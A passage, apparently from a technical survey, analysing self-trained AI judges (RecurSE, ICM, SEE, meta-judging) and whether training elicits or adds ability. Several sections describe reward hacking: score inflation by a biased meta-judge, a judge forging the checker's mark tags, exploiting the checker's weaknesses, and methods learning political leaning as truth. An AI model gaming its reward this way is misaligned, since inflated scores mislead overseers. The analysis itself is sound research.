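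In a second test, the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers from the original Llama model. GPT-4 agreed with its choices 61.7% of the time before the loop and 64.5% after four rounds, but the loop without a meta-judge reached almost the same level, 64.4%. On a separate set of 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, the model trained with the meta-judge scored 57.4%, compared with 53.0% for the one trained without it.

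The answers kept improving after the judging had stalled. This is expected given the generation-verification gap, since even a mediocre judge can keep improving a generator for a while. A rising win rate is therefore poor evidence that the judge has improved.

The meta-judge seems to have caused the stall. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. If an answer deserves 3 out of 5, and one judgment gives it 3 while another gives it 5, a meta-judge with this bias picks the 5 regardless of the reasoning, which trains the judge to give higher scores. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. When two judgments gave equal scores, the rate at which the meta-judge chose whichever came first rose from 48% to 88%. Wu and colleagues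 had corrected for order in their ratings, but they say this order bias still prevented further progress in the third round.

Training a judge to compare judgments can work better when an outside source identifies the right one. *ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to judge pairs of answers and also to compare two of its own analyses of a pair. Human preference labels showed which analysis had led to the right verdict. Average accuracy over four tests was 72.7% for the untrained model, 73.5% after training on verdicts alone and 75.2% after training on both tasks. At 8 billion parameters, the comparisons added only half a point. Learning to compare analyses can therefore help a judge, at least modestly, but this training relied on human labels, which a self-taught judge does not have.

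### A mark for the reasoning

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), usually written RecurSE, introduces a tighter version of the loop. Its judge reads a conversation, an answer and a rubric (a list of criteria), then decides whether the answer meets each criterion rather than giving an overall score. For one test question, the criteria include whether every sentence starts with the word "highway" and whether hyphens separate the sentences correctly.

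Each training step has four parts:

1. The judge assesses an answer eight times. Each time it writes out its reasoning and a YES or NO for every criterion.
2. A copy of the judge, the checker, reads the original material and one complete judgment. It considers whether the judge ruled correctly on each criterion, then gives the whole judgment a mark from 0 to 4. A 4 means that every ruling is right and the analysis is clear, a 2 that about half the rulings are right, and a 0 that all are wrong and the explanation is very poor.
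3. Reinforcement learning makes the judgments with above-average marks more probable and those with below-average marks less so.
4. The checker receives the judge's new weights, and the next step begins.

With $\theta_t$ for the weights at step $t$, $x$ for the material and $z_i$ for the $i$-th judgment, this is

$$s_i = C_{\theta_t}(x, z_i), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \text{update}(\theta_t, \{z_i, s_i\})$$

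where $C$ is the checker and the mark $s_i$ is the only reward. Correct labels never enter this calculation.

The method uses the group-relative formula described earlier, so only the differences between the eight marks matter. A checker that set all eight marks one point too high would train the judge exactly as an accurate checker would.

The loop also rejects badly formatted judgments, including any containing the tags that normally surround the checker's mark. Otherwise the judge could learn to write its own 4 inside those tags, and the loop might read it as the checker's.

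### The shared-output shortcut

In an obvious first design, the checker also answers YES or NO for each criterion, depending on whether the judge ruled correctly, and the reward is the share of YESes. Liu and colleagues found that this fails. They explain the failure by splitting the reward into parts:

$$S = aU + bB + \varepsilon$$

$U$ is the true quality of the reasoning, $B$ is a bias toward writing YES, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The constants $a$ and $b$ set how much quality and bias contribute to the reward. Because the judge and checker share weights, an update that makes YES more likely in the judge's verdicts also makes it more likely in the checker's.

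Suppose the checker answers YES for 70% of correct rulings and 50% of wrong ones, and the judge is right 60% of the time. The average reward is then 0.62. If training raises both of the checker's rates by 20 points but leaves the judge's accuracy unchanged, the average reward rises to 0.82. With the original checker, even a perfect judge would have averaged only 0.70.

The shortcut works only if the checker also favours judgments that contain more YESes, because extra YESes spread equally over all eight judgments would cancel out of the group comparison and couldn't steer the judge. That is plausible for a model that generally leans toward the word, but Liu and colleagues don't estimate $a$ or $b$, so their equation doesn't show how large the problem is.

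Their remedy was the 0-to-4 mark, which uses different tokens from the judge's verdicts. They compared the two formats between steps 10 and 100:

| Checker's output | Judge's YES rate | Reward | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES/NO per criterion | 0.730 to 0.791 | 0.465 to 0.698 | 0.729 to 0.730 |
| One mark from 0 to 4 | 0.707 to 0.695 | 0.484 to 0.656 | 0.724 to 0.787 |

(These accuracies don't line up with the main results on the same test, so the contrast between the rows is more informative than the levels.)

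The new format clearly worked better, probably for more than one reason. It changed the tokens and also asked for a verdict on the whole judgment, including the clarity of the analysis. But it didn't remove all the inflation, since the reward rose by 0.17 while accuracy rose by 0.06. Liu and colleagues say they don't claim $b$ is zero.

### How much the judge improved

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps. They tested it on 100 questions, both with about 250 difficult criteria that people had verified (the hard set) and with all the criteria for those questions (the full set). Four other tests used medical answers (HealthBench), pairs of answers (RubricBench), news summaries (CheckEval) and professional problems (ProfBench). The CheckEval figures are correlations with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect, and the rest are percentages.

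| Test | 9B, untrained | 9B, step 130 | 9B, step 200 | 27B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 | 73.1 |
| Full set | 92.1 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 94.2 |
| HealthBench | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.9 | 85.5 |
| RubricBench | 76.0 | 79.1 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| CheckEval | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 | 0.521 |
| ProfBench | 73.1 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 74.9 |

At step 130, the checkpoint that the stopping rule selected, the judge had improved on every test. The gains on new material were much smaller than the 12.9 points on the hard set, but they are probably real: Liu and colleagues report that all four are statistically significant. (Their tests allow for chance in the choice of test items and not for chance in the training run.)

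The trained 9B judge slightly outscored the untrained 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B, on four of the six tests and came close on ProfBench, but was far behind on CheckEval. Self-training therefore helped roughly as much as tripling the judge's size, except for judging summaries. Anyone able to run the larger model might have got similar verdicts without any training.

By step 200, the judge was worse than at step 130 on every test except the hard set, and on three of them it was worse than before training. The CheckEval correlation fell the furthest, from 0.441 to 0.345.

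Two other models also improved on the hard set, the 27B model from 73.1 to 77.0 and Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, from 55.9 to 61.1. Both gained on all four transfer tests, and neither showed such a steep decline. The 27B model's RubricBench score was still rising at the end of its shorter run of 75 steps.

Liu and colleagues then used the 9B judge to label preference pairs for training the 27B model to answer. This training raised the 27B model's scores by 0.6 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 1.6 on a test of following guidelines and by 2.4 on a test about business procedures. Training on labels from the untrained 9B judge instead lowered the GPQA score by 1.9 points and made little difference to the other two. The trained judge's labels seem to be more useful, even for a larger model, though one training run with each set of labels is weak evidence.

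### Deciding when to stop

Since the judge gets worse if training runs too long, someone has to choose a checkpoint, and the reward can't do it because it keeps rising. Liu and colleagues use the 100 human-verified questions of the hard set. Every ten steps they measure the judge's accuracy $A$ and the checker's error $e$, which is the average distance between the checker's mark and the mark that the judgment deserved, divided by 4. The deserved mark $U$ is 4 times the share of correct rulings. The monitor combines the two as

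$$V = \frac{A + 2(1 - e)}{3}$$

Training depends on differences between the checker's marks, and the error in a difference can be as large as the errors in the two marks combined. If the marks are off by $e$ on average, their differences are off by at most $2e$ on average.

For the 9B judge, the checker's average error was 1.64 points at the start, 1.03 at step 130 and 1.32 at step 200. Combined with the accuracies in the table, these errors give $V$ values of about 0.60, 0.74 and 0.70. Accuracy alone would have selected step 180, where results on two of the four transfer tests were no better than before training. The monitor chose a checkpoint at which all four had improved, so it worked well on this model. On Gemma, accuracy alone would have selected the same checkpoint as the monitor.

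It is less clear that the monitor works for the reason given. A checker that gave every judgment a 4 would be useless for training, but its average error would be 4 times the share of rulings that the judge got wrong, averaged over questions. At step 130 that is about 0.90 points, lower than the real checker's 1.03, and it would raise $V$ from 0.74 to 0.76. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the real checker, because the measure assigns the maximum error to unreadable marks and doesn't account for the instruction to consider clarity. Still, since a useless checker could pass it, the monitor doesn't measure whether the checker ranks judgments correctly.

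The bound has a similar weakness. With an average error of 1.03, it guarantees only that differences between marks are off by at most about 2 points on average, on a scale of 4. An error that large could reverse most of the rankings among eight judgments of one answer.

One result also suggests that the checker hadn't lost its ability to tell judgments apart. Liu and colleagues tried selecting the checkpoint at which the checker's marks correlated best with the deserved marks. For the 9B model that was step 200, when the judge's transfer scores had already fallen. This doesn't refute their account of a deteriorating checker, because marks can correlate well across different questions even if the checker ranks judgments of the same answer poorly. They also read some late outputs and found inflated marks and invented quotations. But the judge may have got worse on new material for some other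 reason, such as specialising too narrowly in the kind of criteria it trained on.

### Which part of the loop did the work

The 9B model was also trained in several other ways. Each cell gives the score at the best checkpoint, then the score at the end of training, except in the last two rows, which have only one result each.

| Source of the training signal | Hard set | CheckEval | HealthBench | RubricBench |
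|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 60.8 | 0.422 | 82.5 | 76.0 |
| Checker updated with the judge | 73.7 / 75.9 | 0.441 / 0.345 | 85.9 / 82.9 | 79.1 / 77.8 |
| Frozen copy of the untrained model | 62.7 / 61.3 | 0.442 / 0.454 | 85.0 / 76.0 | 76.5 / 77.8 |
| Untrained 27B model as checker | 73.1 / 72.4 | 0.471 / 0.459 | 79.8 / 79.7 | 79.9 / 79.4 |
| Agreement with the judge's own majority | 65.3 / 56.5 | 0.447 / 0.435 | 82.5 / 83.5 | 73.1 / 73.0 |
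| 6,400 judgments by stronger models | 64.2 | 0.329 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| About 17,000 judgments by stronger models | 70.2 | 0.394 | 83.5 | 77.1 |

The frozen checker matters most for the dispute between optimists and sceptics. It started out identical to the updated one, but training against it raised the hard-set score by only 1.9 points. The untrained model's marks could therefore support very little improvement on hard criteria. Most of the gain depended on the checker changing along with the judge, which is the kind of bootstrapping optimists predict.

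But the pattern is much weaker on other material. On HealthBench, the frozen checker produced 2.5 of the 3.4 points of improvement before the score collapsed. On CheckEval, it did as well as the updated checker at the best checkpoint and far better by the end. A changing checker might help partly because the judge can't keep exploiting the same weakness in it. This explanation also fits some of the results from *J-Zero*.

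Direct evidence that the checker improved is hard to interpret because the judge improved too. The checker's marks were exactly right for 21.5% of judgments at the start and 48.2% at step 130. Over the same period, the share of judgments that deserved a 4, because every ruling was correct, rose from 33.1% to 53.6%. A checker that always gave a 4 would therefore have gained about 20 percentage points in accuracy.

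When the judge was trained to agree with the majority, its score on the hard set rose a little and then fell below its starting point, roughly as the theory of sharpening predicts. Liu and colleagues chose the hard-set criteria partly because untrained models disagreed about them, and the majority is often wrong on such cases. The marks in RecurSE must therefore have carried some information that a vote over verdicts did not, presumably because the checker also reads the reasoning.

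Liu and colleagues say that the external 27B checker did worse than self-marking across their tests, but their figures are mixed. Training with the checker produced a better judge for RubricBench and CheckEval, with little decline by the end, and a worse one for HealthBench. Where a stronger outside checker is available, it remains a serious alternative to self-marking.

In the last two rows, imitating stronger models was less effective than self-marking, even with 17,000 examples. According to Liu and colleagues, a fixed set of examples becomes too easy as the judge improves, since a useful example needs both a discriminating criterion and an answer that only just meets or fails it. However, RecurSE's questions, answers and criteria are also fixed in advance, and only the judgments are new. The advantage may come from reinforcement learning itself, which trains a model on its own attempts,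 whereas imitation trains it to copy another model's. Reinforcement learning with the stronger models' verdicts as the reward would separate these explanations, but the controls don't include it.

### What still came from outside

RecurSE has no correct labels in its reward, but it does rely on outside material. Its criteria come from RubricHub, a public dataset of automatically generated rubrics. These leave the judge less to work out, because they already set out what a good answer must contain and divide it into small questions. The answers come from a pool of models ranging from small ones to several much stronger than the judge. Liu and colleagues give the number of models as 16 but list 18. The judge therefore practises on a range of quality that it couldn't have produced alone.

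Using the 100 human-verified questions to choose one of 20 checkpoints conveys at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, of information, which is far too little to teach the judge anything about particular verdicts. But that choice made the difference between a judge that had improved on all four transfer tests and one that had improved on two. Liu and colleagues also used these questions to compare the two output formats, so the labels helped justify the design as well as the stopping point.

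Liu and colleagues call their method, RecurSE, "bounded recursive self-improvement", citing a survey by Chen and colleagues. The survey uses "bounded" for loops that improve a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and contrasts these with open-ended loops that also modify the criteria or machinery of improvement. RecurSE falls somewhere between the two, because its rubrics and human-verified questions stay fixed but the evaluator that provides the reward changes at every step.

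None of the controls measures the true-label ceiling. Measuring it would take a run with the same questions and reinforcement learning, but with each judgment rewarded for the share of its rulings that are correct. Liu and colleagues also don't report how well the untrained judge does with a better prompt or a vote over many judgments. Their results therefore can't show whether training drew out ability the judge already had or gave it new ability. No independent replication or detailed critique seems to have appeared in the two months since the paper came out.

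The test criteria make elicitation the more likely explanation for much of the gain. Most criteria in the hard set concern format and instructions, such as the first word of each sentence, and a 9-billion-parameter model can presumably check those if it reads carefully. A checker that rewards careful reading could bring out this ability without giving the judge new knowledge. The gains were smaller on ProfBench, whose criteria include whether a physics result falls between 0.6835 and 0.6841. Even there, the judge doesn't have to solve the problem, because the criterion includes the right answer.

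## Testing whether the ability was already in the base model

RecurSE lacked two controls needed to tell whether training drew out an ability the base model already had or taught it a new one. It used no baseline stronger than one verdict from the untrained model, and it did not closely examine the items that model gets wrong.

### What to compare the trained judge with

The two baselines are the base model's best-effort accuracy and the accuracy of a judge trained on true labels, which serves as the ceiling. Careless measurement can underestimate either one. To measure the base model's best effort, researchers should choose the best prompt, including any worked examples, using labelled items that are not in the final test, and then take the majority vote of the model's answers to that prompt. They should train the ceiling judge on the same items as the self-taught judge, with the same method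 and number of steps.

Average scores can hide acquisition, because a judge might learn something new about a few items and get slightly worse at the rest. Researchers should report results separately for items that the base model reliably misjudges, like the 30 invented proofs with the false lemma. If the base model fails on such items even with the best prompt and with a vote, and the trained judge gets new ones right, it is hard to argue that training only elicited an existing ability.

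An item that the base model seems to get reliably wrong may be one on which it is only guessing. Suppose the model judges 1,000 items 15 times each, with a 50% chance of being right each time. On about 59 of them, it will be right four times or fewer by chance. If the untrained model judged those items again, it would be right about half the time, and researchers could mistake the improvement for learning. To avoid this, they can select items using one set of judgments and measure the untrained model's accuracy using a fresh set.

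A judge that has only become stricter will also reject more of the 30 flawed proofs, along with more valid proofs. Each flawed proof therefore needs a valid counterpart that looks much like it, and the judge should get credit only for telling the two apart.

### Why one right verdict in many proves nothing

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measure a model's reach by pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of passing is

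$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With only two possible verdicts, random guessing produces at least one correct verdict in $k = 10$ attempts 99.9% of the time, so almost any base model would seem to have the ability already.

Yue and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, because a model can reach the right answer to a maths problem through faulty reasoning. They manually checked the base model's reasoning on the hardest school maths questions it ever got right, those with a success rate below 5%. On 24 out of 25, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning.

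The same remedy works for a judge. Researchers can count a rejection only if the written reasoning names the actual flaw, which rules out credit for lucky guesses. If the base model never names a proof's false lemma in several hundred readings and the trained judge often does, the comparison is again evidence that training added the ability. Grading the reasoning is easy when the researchers planted the flaw themselves, but much harder for valid proofs, where there is no single fact that the reasoning must name.

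Another remedy is to measure how well the judge ranks answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, score each statement by the difference between the log-probabilities of a positive and a negative verdict:

$$s(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x)$$

They then compute the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

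Suppose a judge accepts each valid proof with probability 0.95 and each flawed one with probability 0.85. Its more probable verdict is always "valid", so its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%, yet its AUROC is 1. Training could raise the accuracy to 100% just by moving the threshold. Now suppose the base model accepts each valid proof in 8 readings out of 10, and each proof with the false lemma just as often. The AUROC is then 0.5, and no threshold separates the two groups. If training raised the AUROC to 0.8, the judge would have gained a distinction that its earlier verdict probabilities did not contain, at least under that prompt.

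### Predicting a judge's scores before training

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, argue that a base model can largely judge its own answers before anyone trains it to. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base. It writes an answer and then predicts the scores from 0 to 9 that an outside judge, GPT-5.4, will give that answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers measure success by

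$$\text{calibration} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{average error}}{9}\right)^2$$

so 1 is perfect, and 0.63 means that the predictions miss by roughly 1.8 points. In the table, "answer quality" is the average of GPT-5.4's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. SEE is the researchers' own training method.

| Test | Answer quality, untrained | Calibration, untrained | Calibration, reinforcement learning alone | Calibration, SEE |
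|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.731 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.788 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 0.568 | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.609 |
| WildBench | 0.560 | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 |

With only a few examples in its prompt, the untrained model did better than random guessing. On HelpSteer2, the five digits to which it assigned the highest probability included GPT-5.4's score 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five of the ten digits picked at random.

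Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. The untrained model's calibration rises and falls with the quality of its answers, which is what would happen if it gave itself high marks whatever it wrote. In both of the paper's worked examples, it scored its answer 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2. One of those answers wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle, and GPT-5.4 gave that answer 2 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness. The five-digit measure has the same weakness, since a model that always favours high digits will often be right when most scores are high. A better test would check whether the untrained model ranks its good answers above its bad ones, which neither measure shows.

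SEE alternates two kinds of training for 15 cycles. In the first, reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers (70% of the reward) and accurate predictions (30%). In the second, the researchers replace the model's predictions with GPT-5.4's actual scores and fine-tune the model with the loss computed only on those digits. They choose examples from across the score range so that the model can't do well by always predicting a middle score.

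The comparison run used only the reinforcement learning phase, with about 5,000 prompts compared with SEE's 160. SEE did better on all four tests. It still did better when the researchers matched the batch sizes, repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite score the answers. Each result comes from a single training run.

Zhang and colleagues take the small number of examples as a sign that the base model already had the ability. But the model wrote eight answers to each of the 160 prompts in every cycle, so GPT-5.4 scored up to 19,200 answers on five attributes each. The comparison run used about 80,000. SEE probably learned faster because each scored answer in its second phase supplies five exact targets, while reinforcement learning combines everything into one reward. That would help a model whether it was learning a new skill or recovering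 one it already had.

The trained model learned to tell its good answers from its bad ones, since it stayed calibrated across the range of scores. At 4 billion parameters, it presumably had much of the necessary knowledge before training. But every label came from a stronger model, which sometimes had human-scored answers to the same prompt for reference, so the experiment can't show what a judge could have learned from its own labels.

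### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the outside labels. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a pretrained model a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the labels that make most sense together. It scores a labelled set $D$ by

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) - I(D)$$

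Here $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ is its label. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how easily the model can predict each label from all the other labelled claims. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both marked true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$. Without $I(D)$, the search can give every claim the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

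Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the existing ones. It can also return to a claim it has already labelled.
3. It repairs any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination of labels with the highest score.
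4. It keeps the change if $U$ rises by some amount $\Delta$. If $U$ falls, it keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ declines as the search goes on.

With the researchers' settings, a change that lowers $U$ by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 21% chance at the thousandth. Accepting such changes early lets the search escape from a bad start. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell only moderately.

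ICM differs from a majority vote because it considers the claims together. A model that is unsure of one solution may infer what "true" means in this dataset after seeing twenty others. The table below shows how accurately Llama 3.1 models judged new items after learning from different labels. School maths used the 8-billion-parameter model, and the rest used the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Human or true labels |
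|---|---|---|---|
| Marking school maths solutions | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (true) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (true) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (crowdsourced) |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (true) |

ICM came within about a point of the true-label ceiling on all three tasks that had one. It beat the crowdsourced labels, but those came from one annotator per item, while the test used the majority verdict of four. Part of ICM's advantage is probably due to noise in the individual annotations.

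The blogger task is the clearest case of a model doing better than people. Five annotators identified the male author only 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have taught the model many mistakes. ICM reached about 80% without their labels. A self-taught judge can therefore surpass the people who would otherwise have supervised it, but the true-label result suggests that this one did not surpass its base model's own competence.

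Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM should fail. They made pairs of poems in which exactly one contained the word "sun" and counted that one as the better poem. They then asked the model to judge which poem was better, without telling it this rule. ICM did no better than guessing, as the data-processing inequality predicts when neither the model's weights nor the poems contain information about the preference.

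Another control supports the elicitation account more directly. Wen and colleagues flipped some correct labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. These labels worked substantially worse than ICM's as examples in a prompt. They suspect that ICM's labels are easier for the model to follow because they fit its own understanding of the task, including its mistakes.

### A reward model without human labels

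The most ambitious experiment used the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. A variant of ICM labelled which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on the same pairs with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production. They then used each reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes.

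A separate reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were particularly good for maths and coding, where answers are more clearly right or wrong.

Although the assistants were equally good, the Sonnet reward model trained with human labels did better on average on RewardBench than the one trained with ICM. The difference was concentrated in two difficult categories, one of them maths, where most of the reward models were close to guessing and the one with human labels reached 66%. A test for acquisition should examine items like these, because the judge learned something there from 5,000 good labels that ICM did not find. With only 512 labels, the human-labelled reward model fell 6% behind an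 ICM one that used all 5,000 pairs.

### How high the ceiling was

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, examined which parts of ICM improve accuracy. They first put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the untrained model's accuracy and its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the examples must help by showing the model the type of question and the answer format.

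In one simple method, the model labels some claims, the researchers correct contradictions, and the results become examples for the next round. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap to the true-label ceiling, and fine-tuning on such labels closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap. ICM's elaborate search may therefore not be necessary to match or nearly match the ceiling on these datasets.

The ceiling was also low because Wen and colleagues had used about 2,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 for the maths and helpfulness tasks, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly 10 points. The self-labelling methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50% or 55% accuracy. Correct labels mainly bring out what the model already knows when the dataset is small, but a larger set also teaches it new things, and the model's own labels don't match those gains.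 Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this size, so it might have done better.

They also found problems in the original experiments. A stray space at the end of the prompts probably lowered the untrained model's scores. With their own prompt, the untrained model got about 75% on the blogger task, against about 65% in the original paper, which left much less for ICM to elicit. On the misconceptions test, the consistency rule grouped answers by whether their true labels matched. If a question came with four wrong answers, the model could infer from the rule that all four had the same label, so recognising one as wrong was enough to label the others. This outside signal makes the 90.9% hard to interpret.

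Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM reliably either. With the published code and settings that the original researchers confirmed, label accuracy on the helpfulness task rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search had finished 256 items. Someone with correct labels could have stopped the search before accuracy fell, but the method is meant for cases where nobody has them.

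Mutual predictability also rewards any regular pattern, whether or not it relates to truth. Canavan and colleagues tested this with political statements that had separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. They used several unsupervised methods to label the statements for accuracy, but nearly all of them produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Adding a note to maths problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. They tested the simpler relabelling method instead of ICM, but ICM's objective gives no obvious protection against this problem. A judge that learned the wrong distinction would look confident and consistent, so nobody would notice the error without correct labels.

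### Moral judgments

Even careful human labelers disagree when judging conduct. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to four pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 everyday moral questions from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced judgments, ICM's labels matched human judgments at least 81% of the time for every model. The chat versions of the same models, given ordinary prompts, matched them less often.

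The gains varied with the kind of moral question. On commonsense cases, such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for the smaller Llama model and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. On utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, accuracy rose only from 52% to 60% for Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The pattern also fits the poem experiment, since a model's training data is full of common moral verdicts but probably not of fine comparisons of pleasantness.

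Another test measured whether models affirm the same human rights for 213 social groups. The pretrained models failed on 12.0% of statements and the chat models on 9.9%, while ICM's labels failed on 4.1%. Requiring coherence across many similar statements may be especially useful here, because bias often involves treating similar cases differently.

Fine-tuning on ICM's labels roughly matched fine-tuning on human ones, but the comparison doesn't cleanly measure the best performance true labels could give, because the paper describes the human-label runs as starting from chat models and the ICM runs as starting from pretrained ones. In a final experiment, a reward model trained on 4,000 ICM labels was 71% to 75% accurate, slightly behind one trained on human labels. A policy trained on the ICM reward model's scores won 71.7% of comparisons with a policy trained on the human-label reward model's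 scores. These comparisons add little evidence because the paper doesn't say who or what judged them.

### Whether reinforcement learning extends reasoning

The case for elicitation is plausible largely because of research on problem solving. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer against a key or a set of tests and rewards the model only for correct ones. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training on maths, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

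They concluded that training had made the models quicker to find some solutions they could already reach, but unable to find others. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve. This matters for self-taught judges because several of the loops described earlier include text from stronger models.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) objects that the total number of solvable problems hides both gains and losses. It follows problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and finds that training makes a fair number of them solvable, including some on a held-out benchmark. The total still falls because more problems become unsolvable than solvable. Chance could account for some of these gains. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times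 in a row, so a second batch of 256 attempts would solve about 40% of such problems without any training. Separating the effect of training from chance therefore requires a fresh sample from the base model, as it does for misjudged items.

Other replies disagree about what would extend the range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training has no correct answer to reinforce if every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. Its title claims that a curriculum can overcome this. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no detectable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. It interprets them as newly built, though features that already existed but were too weak to detect would look the same.

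*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position that explains much of the conflict. The chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 40-step solution less than once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises this to 95%, it completes the solution 13% of the time. The model could already do each step, but it would not have produced the whole solution in any realistic number of attempts. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also describes evidence that models learn to combine skills from pretraining, and says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new skills. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the dispute as unresolved.

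The most plausible position seems to be the middle one, in which sharpening explains most of the measured gains but some problems may still become newly solvable.

### From solving to judging

These results apply only in part to judges. A solver may never sample a correct answer to a hard problem, but a judge soon samples both verdicts, so correct labels always give it a correct verdict to reinforce. That may be why human labels helped the Sonnet reward model in categories where others did no better than guessing. A self-taught judge has no such labels, while the solvers in this dispute were trained with an answer key. If even correct rewards mostly sharpen abilities the base model already has, there is little reason to expect more from labels the model made itself.

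Getting better at solving problems also doesn't necessarily make a model better at detecting errors. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school maths. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions and trained a simple classifier to detect them from the model's internal activity. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the classifier's AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout. The mistakes were already detectable from the model's internal activity, and learning to solve more problems did not make them easier to detect.

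This evidence comes from one small model that improved slightly. The first measurement came after 200 training steps, so any earlier change would not appear. A classifier can also find information that the model never uses in its verdicts. If that is the case here, training could elicit the ability by connecting the judge's verdicts to a signal that already exists in the model.

The argument about long solutions does apply to judging. Suppose a judge wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps. It will accept a valid 40-step proof only 13% of the time, so a majority vote over whole-proof verdicts will reject it. If training on short proofs cuts the rate of false objections to 1%, the judge will accept the long proof 67% of the time, and the majority vote will accept it too. This improvement is acquisition if the baseline is the base model's majority vote on whole proofs. But if the base model's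 mistakes are independent, it would also have accepted the proof almost every time when prompted to vote on each step separately, and the improvement is elicitation relative to that baseline.

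## What happens when a policy is trained against a judge of its own level

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from fixed sets of answers. Training a policy on a judge's scores shifts the policy's answers toward whatever the judge accepts. A mistake that the judge misses barely lowers its measured accuracy if the mistake is rare in the test set, but training can make that mistake common.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as its agreement with the true quality on how to rank pairs of answers. For a question $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of answer pairs, this is

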